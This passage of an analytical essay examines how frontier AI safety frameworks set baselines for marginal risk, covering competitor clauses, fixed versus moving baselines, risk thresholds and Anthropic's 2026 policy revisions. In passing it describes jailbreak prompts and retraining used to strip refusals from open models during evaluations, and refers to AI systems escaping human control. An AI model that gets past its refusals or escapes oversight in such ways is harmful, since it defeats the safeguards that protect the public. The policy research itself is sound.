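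Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm that the owners caused together.

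Meta has since replaced its main test. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had evaluated its new model, Muse Spark, under an updated safety framework. Under Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Meta then deploys it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Two equal models can both contribute substantially, so a model can now reach this threshold even if an equal one already exists. "Uniquely enable" remains only in one of the two routes to the Critical threshold, for a deployment whose risk Meta cannot mitigate.

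Meta, the company whose wording had given other models the most weight, has also moved most of the way to a baseline without AI. It now covers an outcome only if people could not cause it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". Its cybersecurity scenarios compare the cost or time of an attack with what would be feasible if frontier AI did not exist. Meta still evaluates comparable models, including other companies', but uses them to anticipate risks and to put its results in context.

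Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February, repeats the comparison with available open-weight models word for word. The comparison is part of a wider assessment that also covers outside factors. In 2025 that assessment was to "inform" the model's risk rating, but now it "may also inform" it, which gives Microsoft more discretion. The people recommending a deployment must also argue that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. This biases the decision towards caution, because it weighs only the added benefit against all the risk that remains after safeguards.

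Amazon's wording was still in place in October 2025, when Williams and colleagues compiled the companies' policies. The wording is ambiguous about other models, and the table shows how much this matters for the weaker candidate.

None of these frameworks quantifies how much uplift is too much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to act on "material" uplift without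 saying how much that is, it will be hard to show that the company broke its promise.

### What a developer has to know

The moving baseline in principle contains every model that anyone can download, but a developer tests only a handful. It will overestimate the risk its own model adds if it misses a strong rival model, which at least errs on the side of caution, and underestimate that risk if it credits a rival model with abilities it doesn't have. Williams and colleagues warn that other companies' published results may be incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate performance. A developer can avoid much of this problem by downloading open-weight rival models and running its own tests on them.

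Even good scores can mislead if the developer looks only at the best rival on each test. Suppose one available model gets 80% on planning and 40% on troubleshooting, and another gets the reverse. A new model that gets 78% on both trails the leader on each test, but it is the first to be good at both. It adds little for someone who can combine the two older models but a lot for someone who can manage only one. In OpenAI's comparison, which was partly of this kind, no single open model consistently beat the others in biology.

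The developer also has to know whether it pushed every model equally hard. Let s be a model's score as released and w its score after someone has removed its refusals and trained it for the task. Because anyone can retrain open weights, the useful comparison is

w(new model) − w(best rival)

OpenAI tested gpt-oss after retraining it (w) but tested the Chinese models without retraining (s), because it didn't have the capacity to retrain them all. It used jailbreak prompts to get around their refusals on the long questions about biological threats. Further training would probably have raised the rivals' scores, so OpenAI's method is more likely to have overstated gpt-oss's lead than to have hidden one. A developer that compared its own model as released with retrained rivals would understate its model's lead, possibly by a lot. On those long questions, gpt-oss scored about 0% as released because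 it refused to answer, but after retraining it passed the approximate expert score of 20%.

Chance can also obscure small differences between models. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, so two models that score about the same could actually differ by a few points.

Finally, test scores measure what a model can do at its best, not how many people can use it. Wallace and colleagues treated scores as the only factor in marginal risk, but acknowledged that how easy a model is to run or fine-tune might also matter. It plausibly did for gpt-oss, since the larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16.

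The two Inkling models differ much more in ease of use than in general ability. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model scores 40 on an index of general ability, against 41 for the larger one, and is slightly better at some coding tests. In compressed form it needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the larger model needs 600. Judged by peak general ability, Inkling-Small added almost nothing to the model its developer had released two weeks earlier, but it reached people who can afford one top-end processor and not four.

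In the simple model of risk as N × p × D, a release like this may raise N, the number of people who attempt an attack, even if it leaves p unchanged for a well-funded attacker. The increase may be small because outside companies host both Inkling models, so anyone can use them without buying hardware. However, a host can close the accounts of people who misuse them.

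## The case for a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk

If the baseline includes every released model, one developer's dangerous release makes the next developer's model look safer. In the worked example, counting the models released since 2023 lowers the candidate's marginal risk from six points to one. This strengthens the case for releasing the candidate, even though it is just as dangerous and the world has become worse.

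Some critics of the marginal risk approach would still subtract the baseline risk from a model's risk, but would fix the baseline at a set date so that later releases can't raise it. Others would drop the subtraction and ask whether the total risk is acceptable at all.

### Holding the baseline still

Chen and Alaga argue for more care with baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They warn that if developers shift towards baselines that include the most dangerous models already available, each new model may look only slightly worse than what came before it, while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. This can happen even if every developer is honest and calculates correctly.

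Suppose a developer may release any model that adds less than two percentage points to attackers' success rate. The 9% candidate passes if the developer compares it with today's best open-weight model, but fails against the models of 2023. The fixed comparison keeps a running total of everything that has happened since 2023, including other developers' releases. (It also catches a developer who gets under the limit by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.)

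*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with others can help to estimate how much risk its release adds, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects most strongly to developers of open-weight models justifying each release by comparing it with their previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Risk grows exponentially only if each release is allowed to increase it by a proportion of its current level, such as 10%. If each release is allowed to add a fixed amount, risk grows linearly, but still without limit.

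Most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline to judge whether a system is acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers have no shared baseline, and some compare their models with human performance instead of with other tools. This makes it hard for outsiders to track total risk. If one company reports a two-point increase in risk over web search and another reports a one-point increase over a rival's model, nobody can add the two figures or tell which model is more dangerous.

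Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. These recommendations are modest, since a developer could follow all of them and still use a moving baseline. The last is the hardest to follow, because much of the aggregate risk may come from other companies' models. Where those models have open weights, preparation would have to rely largely on better defences, such as patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Somebody would also have to decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable.

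### Anthropic's baseline in 2023

Anthropic's first safety framework left rivals' models out of the baseline. It defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that "wouldn’t have occurred without it" (Anthropic, 2023). Taken alone, this definition has the same weakness as Meta's later "uniquely enable" test. If two models were equally dangerous, neither would count as a catastrophic risk, because the other could cause the same harm.

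Anthropic avoided this problem by excluding other advanced AI systems from the comparison. It wanted to prevent a "race to the bottom", and reasoned that a catastrophic risk from another company's language model did not make the same risk acceptable in its own model.

The baseline could still move for other reasons. Under the 2023 policy, a model that needed strict protections might later need only lighter ones if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. Anthropic was therefore comparing its models with the present world as it would be without other advanced AI, rather than with the world of a past year. The baseline would rise if a journal published a hazardous laboratory protocol, but not if a rival's chatbot gave the same protocol to anyone who asked.

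There is a reason to treat other companies' models differently from published information when setting a baseline. AI companies respond to each other's releases, so a rule that lets one company relax its standards when another does can lower everyone's. Journals don't base their publication decisions on AI companies' safeguards. But the distinction is hard to maintain once someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, because the answer is then published information too.

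Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave competitors a larger role, but a footnote in the 2026 version keeps a fixed baseline. One of the policy's thresholds concerns the development of new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world where the best AI models available are those of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, Anthropic's model could not reach the threshold once a rival's model could replace the specialists, because no team would then need to recruit one.

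### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed baseline becomes harder to test as it ages. A trial that compares a model with web search needs some participants to work without AI, and fewer people are now willing to. METR, which also studies AI's effect on programmers' productivity, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks. In August it began a new experiment in which 57 developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

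METR (2026) reported that a growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Among developers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the result unreliable and probably an underestimate of the speedup, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones AI would have sped up most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

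That experiment was about ordinary software work. A misuse trial can be shorter and give everyone the same task, which avoids some of these problems but not all. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. One expected much more cheating by the control group than in a drug trial, where those participants usually can't get the drug. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people who used AI admit it and the researchers can exclude their data.

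These measures can stop people from using AI during a trial, but they can't undo years of using it beforehand. Someone who learned laboratory methods from a chatbot brings that knowledge into the control group, so the group does better and the new model looks less helpful. Someone out of practice at working unaided has the opposite effect. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A control group without AI in 2026 is therefore an imperfect substitute for people with the tools of 2021. Paskov and colleagues point out that an outdated baseline no longer reflects realistic conditions, while one that keeps moving can hide large changes in what people can do.

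Researchers can also estimate the baseline without a control group. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which experts in the field then review. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business. It compares a case where attackers make no significant use of AI with one where they all use it fully.

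Comparing current risk with a baseline from before AI works best where there are good records from that period. There are many for ransomware, but nobody has comparable records for engineered pandemics. The comparison also measures the effect of AI as a whole, so a developer can't use it to find how much of the increase in risk comes from its own model.

If the baseline is fixed at a past year, the measured increase in risk also includes the effects of other changes since then. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment would have raised attackers' success rate from 3% in 2023 to 4% today even without newer models. A developer who subtracts the 2023 figure from today's 9% would attribute to models one percentage point that came from the equipment. To isolate the effect of AI, the developer has to estimate what today's success rate would be without newer models, which nobody can observe directly.

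The most serious drawback of a fixed baseline is that it can block a release that changes little. A developer that withheld the candidate in the worked example would deprive honest users of it to prevent one successful attack in a hundred. As models improve, even those well behind the frontier will exceed a baseline from 2023, so the rule will flag nearly every model and give little help in choosing between them.

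A developer can reduce this drawback by making both comparisons, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the two conflict, the developer still needs a rule for deciding between them, and the choice depends partly on how other developers would probably react. Preventing one attack in a hundred is the whole benefit of withholding the model only if nobody else changes their plans in response.

### The objection to comparing at all

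Some critics think that comparing a model's risk with a baseline is a mistake, whichever baseline is used. They give the example of a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. If this laboratory learned that another was just as careless, nobody would conclude that the first one's conduct had become acceptable.

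The critics' verdict on the laboratory holds even if the baseline risk is subtracted. If the accidents are independent, one laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing at least one pandemic in a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them. Either laboratory therefore adds about 10 percentage points even with the other in the baseline, which is enough to reject both. The mistake is to assume that the added risk is small because another laboratory is equally dangerous. That assumption is more plausible for two models that could help the same attacker than for two laboratories that could each have an accident. The comparison with a laboratory therefore fits best where the danger is that an AI system itself escapes human control.

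The critics also have a moral objection that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. They argue that a company can't excuse putting everyone's lives at risk by pointing out that other companies do the same, because the people in danger haven't agreed to it and another company's recklessness doesn't change that. They accept that the excuse is sometimes reasonable. For example, a driver who keeps pace with traffic slightly above the speed limit may be safer than one who insists on the limit.

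A supporter of the moving baseline can reply that potential victims gain nothing from a developer's restraint if the same attack happens anyway. This reply is strong if only the number of attacks matters, but weaker if people are also responsible for harms they help cause together, as in the asbestos cases.

The critics also argue that the comparison undermines cooperation. They think developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, whereas a marginal calculation treats rivals' decisions as fixed. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of publishing a model that makes some attack possible. The chance that at least one does so is 87.5%. If one company drops out, the chance falls to 75%, so each can truthfully say that its own decision adds only 12.5 percentage points. If all three agree to drop out, the chance falls to zero. Their separate contributions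 add up to 37.5 points, less than half of the reduction from the agreement.

The example doesn't show that any company miscalculated or that an agreement is within reach. If a company's rivals will go ahead whatever it does, 12.5 points is the correct figure for the risk its release adds. But if its restraint would persuade even one of them to hold back, that figure is too low. If the whole industry treats a small added risk as sufficient grounds for release, companies have little reason to try to persuade each other to hold back.

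Expectations about rivals can also become self-fulfilling. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if companies counted the risk from systems that competitors had not yet released, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so. A company that includes forecasts in its baseline, rather than only models that anyone can already download, can justify its own release by citing a competitor's release that may never happen.

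Critics add that dividing the total risk among leading developers doesn't help much, because there are too few of them. If ten companies contributed equally to a 10% chance of catastrophe, and their contributions added up, each would add one percentage point. Few people would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe from a single company. Overlap between the companies would reduce the risk each one adds, as in the example with three, while fiercer competition could raise the total.

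Some defenders of the leading developers say that this criticism misses their argument for taking part, which is that a careful company improves the odds of a good outcome, not that it adds only a little danger. This is also a claim about marginal effects, namely that R(B with m) is lower than R(B). The company would have to show that its safety research and influence outweigh the danger of its models and the extra pressure it puts on its competitors.

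Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. One reason is that each airline's crashes add to the total instead of replacing the other's. Some harms from AI add up in the same way. Bad medical advice, for example, is likely to hurt more people as more people use models that give it.

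The other reason also applies to deliberate misuse. If an airline is unsafe, people expect the regulator to make it improve or stop it flying, so its rivals have no cause to ask for weaker rules. An AI developer that learns of a rival's unsafe model can rarely count on a regulator to do either.

### Stating how much risk is too much

If comparing a model with its rivals doesn't settle whether to release it, a developer could use a risk threshold, which limits risk directly. For example, it might require that the probability of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage with a model rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold doesn't specify that probability. Aviation has a risk threshold, since regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

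Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a marginal risk threshold for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. But they want companies to express the increase as an amount of harm, not as a percentage of the existing harm. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because many more people die of heart attacks. They also want a clear definition of the baseline, including whether it contains the company's own earlier systems.

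Marginal and absolute risk can be equal for dangers that AI creates. No AI system could escape human control in a world without AI, so if B is such a world, R(B) is zero for that risk. The two differ if B includes other developers' systems, which might also escape.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours absolute thresholds because the baseline risk is highly uncertain and can fluctuate. It criticised a tentative Anthropic threshold that tied the acceptable risk of AI misuse to the risk of misuse without AI. Under such a rule, if terrorism without AI became twice as likely, the permitted risk from AI would also double, even though nobody would be more willing to bear it and there would be a good argument for permitting less.

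In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should estimate the total risk their approach poses to society and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They say the estimate should include the chance that nobody anticipates a dangerous capability, that tests fail to detect it, or that safeguards don't work. An uplift trial leaves out all of these because its designers have to choose a known danger to test for.

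Collman and his co-authors reviewed five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025. They found no statement of how much risk a company would accept after applying its safeguards, and no plan for quantifying that risk. NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would consider halting. They also believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Many developers disagree, but the request for numbers doesn't depend on that belief. A company that considers the danger negligible could publish its estimate and let others check the reasoning.

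Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used the language of an absolute limit. It repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". It gave no figure for "acceptable", so outsiders could not tell how strict the limit was. The 2026 version dropped the commitment to reach that level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic instead promised regular reports that assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits of its models justify it. This answers part of what Collman and his co-authors asked for, although a company can describe an overall level of risk without putting a number on it.

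### The difficulty of enforcing a limit

The main practical objection to risk thresholds is that the probabilities are poorly known. Suppose a developer will not release a model with more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. It thinks people could try to cause one between once a century and once a year, and that an attempt with the model's help would have a 0.1% to 10% chance of success. The yearly probability is then between one in 100,000 and one in ten. The limit falls within that range, so the developer could find the model acceptable or unacceptable by choosing different assumptions. An aircraft manufacturer faces a far narrower range because it can test components until they break and study records from millions of flights.

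Collman and colleagues answer that even a guess is better than no number, because a company can update it and others can dispute it. This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for letting an estimate decide a release, particularly when the company that makes it profits from a low one. Koessler and her co-authors propose a compromise in which companies would use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, since these are easier to test. The company would still have to guess at the risk, but it would do so before it had a finished model that it wanted to sell.

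Estimates of marginal risk rest on similar guesses, unless the model adds almost no risk. But a limit on total risk has the further problem that somebody has to divide it among developers. Suppose everyone agrees that all models together should pose no more than a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and five developers each add 0.4 percentage points. Each is under the limit, but together they reach 2%. Equal shares would allow each developer 0.2 points, but a sixth developer would also want a share. The developers could dispute the shares indefinitely unless some authority had the power to set them.

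Open-weight models make the division even harder. If models that nobody can withdraw already account for 1.5%, the limit has been exceeded before anyone decides on the next release. Taken literally, the limit would then forbid every new model, even one that added no danger. To avoid this, an authority would have to ask how much each release adds to the total, which is a marginal calculation. A limit on total risk therefore still requires comparison, but once the allowance has run out, a small increase is no longer acceptable merely because it is small.

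Anthropic said it changed its policy in 2026 because no such authority existed. It argued that the risk that matters to society is the total from all developers, and that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without any, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which of them must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. It wants countries that do this through regulation to harmonise their standards. Koessler and her co-authors likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

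A company can limit its own contribution without waiting for a regulator. One of the five developers in the example could hold itself to 0.2 percentage points and publish the evidence. This alone would lower the total only from 2% to 1.8%. All five would have to do the same to reach the limit, and if one company makes its restraint conditional on the others, it gives each of them a reason to wait.

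## Rules that let a developer lower safeguards when others have

A developer can give rivals' models some weight, but not decisive weight, by publishing rules in advance on when another company's weaker safeguards would justify relaxing its own and what it must do if it does so. By April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published such rules.

METR suggested something similar when it proposed safety frameworks in 2023. A developer could keep building more capable models if it believed the risks from others doing so were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who quotes the suggestion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026),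 worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

### The clauses of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's 2023 policy left rival models out of the baseline. It let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this exception with one for ordinary competition. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

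OpenAI's first framework had no clause letting the company lower its safeguards when other developers had lowered theirs, but OpenAI added one in April 2025. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and revised it in September.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | made a similarly capable model publicly available with weaker security |
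| Proof | none specified | rigorous confirmation | none specified |
| Added risk | "small" | no meaningful rise in the overall risk of severe harm | none specified |
| Lowest level allowed | none specified | more protective than the rival | none specified |
| Public duties | acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | announce the change and share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger | none specified |

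OpenAI's conditions were the strictest. Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival, but OpenAI had to confirm that the rival's model already existed. OpenAI also had to stay more protective than the rival, which it said was to avoid a race to the bottom. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 90%, 60% and 20% of attempted misuse. If the two more careful companies follow OpenAI's rule, they can lower their safeguards to just above 20% but no further. Anthropic's clause would not have stopped it from going below 20%, and the other companies could then have cited Anthropic to justify lowering their own.

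But a company that cut its safeguards from 90% to 21% would still be more protective than its rival. OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk meaningfully should prevent such a cut, though OpenAI did not put a figure on "meaningfully".

DeepMind's first clause was the broadest. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September, but still argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry applies them. The condition in the table covers only security against theft of a model's weights. DeepMind also allowed itself to adjust this security if it judged that the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks.

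The EU's code of practice also treats security separately. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, such as safeguards against misuse, and Commitment 6 covers security. The code appears to permit a comparison with open models, which falls under Commitment 6.

It makes sense to limit the security comparison to open models. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't cut off their access. The same is true of someone who downloads a rival's open-weight model, but not of someone who uses a closed one. DeepMind's phrase "publicly available models" could include closed models that anyone can use through an app. A thief might instead be able to steal the weights of a poorly guarded closed model, but until somebody does, a theft from DeepMind would still give criminals something new.

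### Three judgements about a rival

Before a company uses a competitor clause, it has to judge whether a rival's model is dangerous enough to count, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues found that companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would make these judgements or deal with the difficulties.

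Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), without having established that the model needed them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* then found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low. A company assessing a rival's model usually has much less evidence than Anthropic and METR had here.

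A company that assumes its own model might be dangerous adds safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But under a competitor clause, making the same assumption about a rival's model gives the company a reason to remove safeguards. Such a clause should therefore require strong evidence that the rival's model is dangerous, as OpenAI's did. Joint testing could provide some of that evidence, and Williams and colleagues note that companies have occasionally collaborated on evaluations.

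Safeguards are hard to judge from outside because companies keep some of them secret, and a model's behaviour may not reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques. A company that overlooks some of a rival's safeguards will overestimate how far it may relax its own.

Outsiders can also miss gaps in a developer's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A rival that tested only the public version of Claude could not have discovered this.

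To judge total risk, a company must decide how much extra risk is "small" or not "meaningful", and which safeguards it can relax without exceeding that amount. The answer differs between accidents, which increase with the number of users, and deliberate misuse, which depends partly on whether attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it.

The more rivals a company assesses, the more likely it is to trigger the clause by mistake, because wrongly judging just one of them to be careless is enough. Suppose a company assesses five rivals and, for each, has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the rival has a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 41%. The errors may also favour the company. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others,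 and that competitive pressure could make this worse.

A company that relaxes its safeguards may also increase its legal liability. It would find it hard to argue in court that a harm was unforeseeable when it had already recognised the risk and guarded against it. Strong safeguards can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation, so keeping them may cost less than a comparison with careless rivals suggests.

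### The argument about losing the lead

In 2024 Anthropic defended its clause by saying that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic made the stronger claim that a careful developer could make the world less safe by pausing alone, partly because the developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

Karnofsky writes that this seemed urgent because Anthropic's old policy implied that it would have to protect its weights from state-backed thieves once its models reached certain thresholds. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the models would reach them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded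 that nobody could yet achieve the highest of its security levels.

Karnofsky also thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company wishes it could be more careful but rushes because the others do. If he is right, a company's promise to pause would not restrain its competitors.

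The best reply is that a pause can change what others do. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed version 3.0 for GovAI, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They don't expect the same reaction if a company reports that the risk is unacceptably high but defends its decision to go ahead.

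An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful company continues, 11% if it pauses and less careful rivals take the lead, and 4% if its pause leads to rules that bind everyone. If q is the chance that a pause leads to such rules, the risk after a pause is

11% × (1 − q) + 4% × q

This is below 10% if q is more than about 14%. However, the 10% assumes that the company keeps its safeguards. If it has to weaken them to keep up, and the risk with it in the lead is therefore 10.8%, pausing is better if q is more than about 3%. The argument for staying in the lead gets weaker as the company becomes less careful, which is a good reason for a condition like OpenAI's that a company remain more protective than its rival.

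Karnofsky in effect answers that q is currently very small. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused under such conditions, people would think it was raising a false alarm, while its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that a company in the lead is more believable when it calls for everyone to stop.

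The ASL-3 example is good evidence that a grey zone exists. But the grey zone also limits what a company can achieve by disclosure, because evidence too weak to make people take a pause seriously is unlikely to alarm them in a report. Karnofsky predicts that if Anthropic had used its old clause in today's environment, nobody would have been concerned or done anything. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't want the company to commit to one because he is not confident that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance.

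### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others did, but moved protection against theft by states to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

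Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with stricter safeguards and could lower them if competitors were doing less. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, but it acknowledges that it often won't. Uncertainty about competitors used to be a reason to keep the stricter safeguards, but now it can leave Anthropic with no commitment to adopt them.

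The commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix, and most apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic uses this term only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Its models cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

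| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
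| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A strong competitor has weaker safeguards, and Anthropic has no significant lead | None |

Anthropic's table does not include the situation in the last row. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers it the most likely one and assumes Anthropic would in practice go ahead as long as it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions, not a robust solution to the coordination problem. He argues that if Anthropic promised to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors' safeguards, it might have to make a large sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

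Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. It calls this "marginal risk analysis" and defines it as an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a risk that Anthropic cannot avoid today may still be avoidable for society. Anthropic cannot remove a rival's model from the market, but regulators might be able to restrict a closed one, and Anthropic can lobby them to do so.

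The policy attaches conditions to this argument. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. It must also make four further disclosures if it finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and if it relies partly on marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. It then has to describe

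- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

These disclosures go into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each report. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic created to help keep it to its public mission, must also explicitly approve the report.

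OpenAI's 2025 clause limited how far the company could lower its safeguards, while Anthropic's policy mainly governs what the company must explain and who must agree. Anthropic also decides for itself whether these requirements apply. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is not high, it doesn't have to make any of the four disclosures, and if it decides that the marginal argument played only a minor part, it doesn't need the additional approvals.

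Anthropic has not changed the rules on marginal risk since version 3.0, but it has made some related changes. In version 3.1 it clarified that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. Since version 3.2 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval. In version 3.4 Anthropic promised to disclose each time it removes material from the public version of a report.

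### GovAI's mixed verdict

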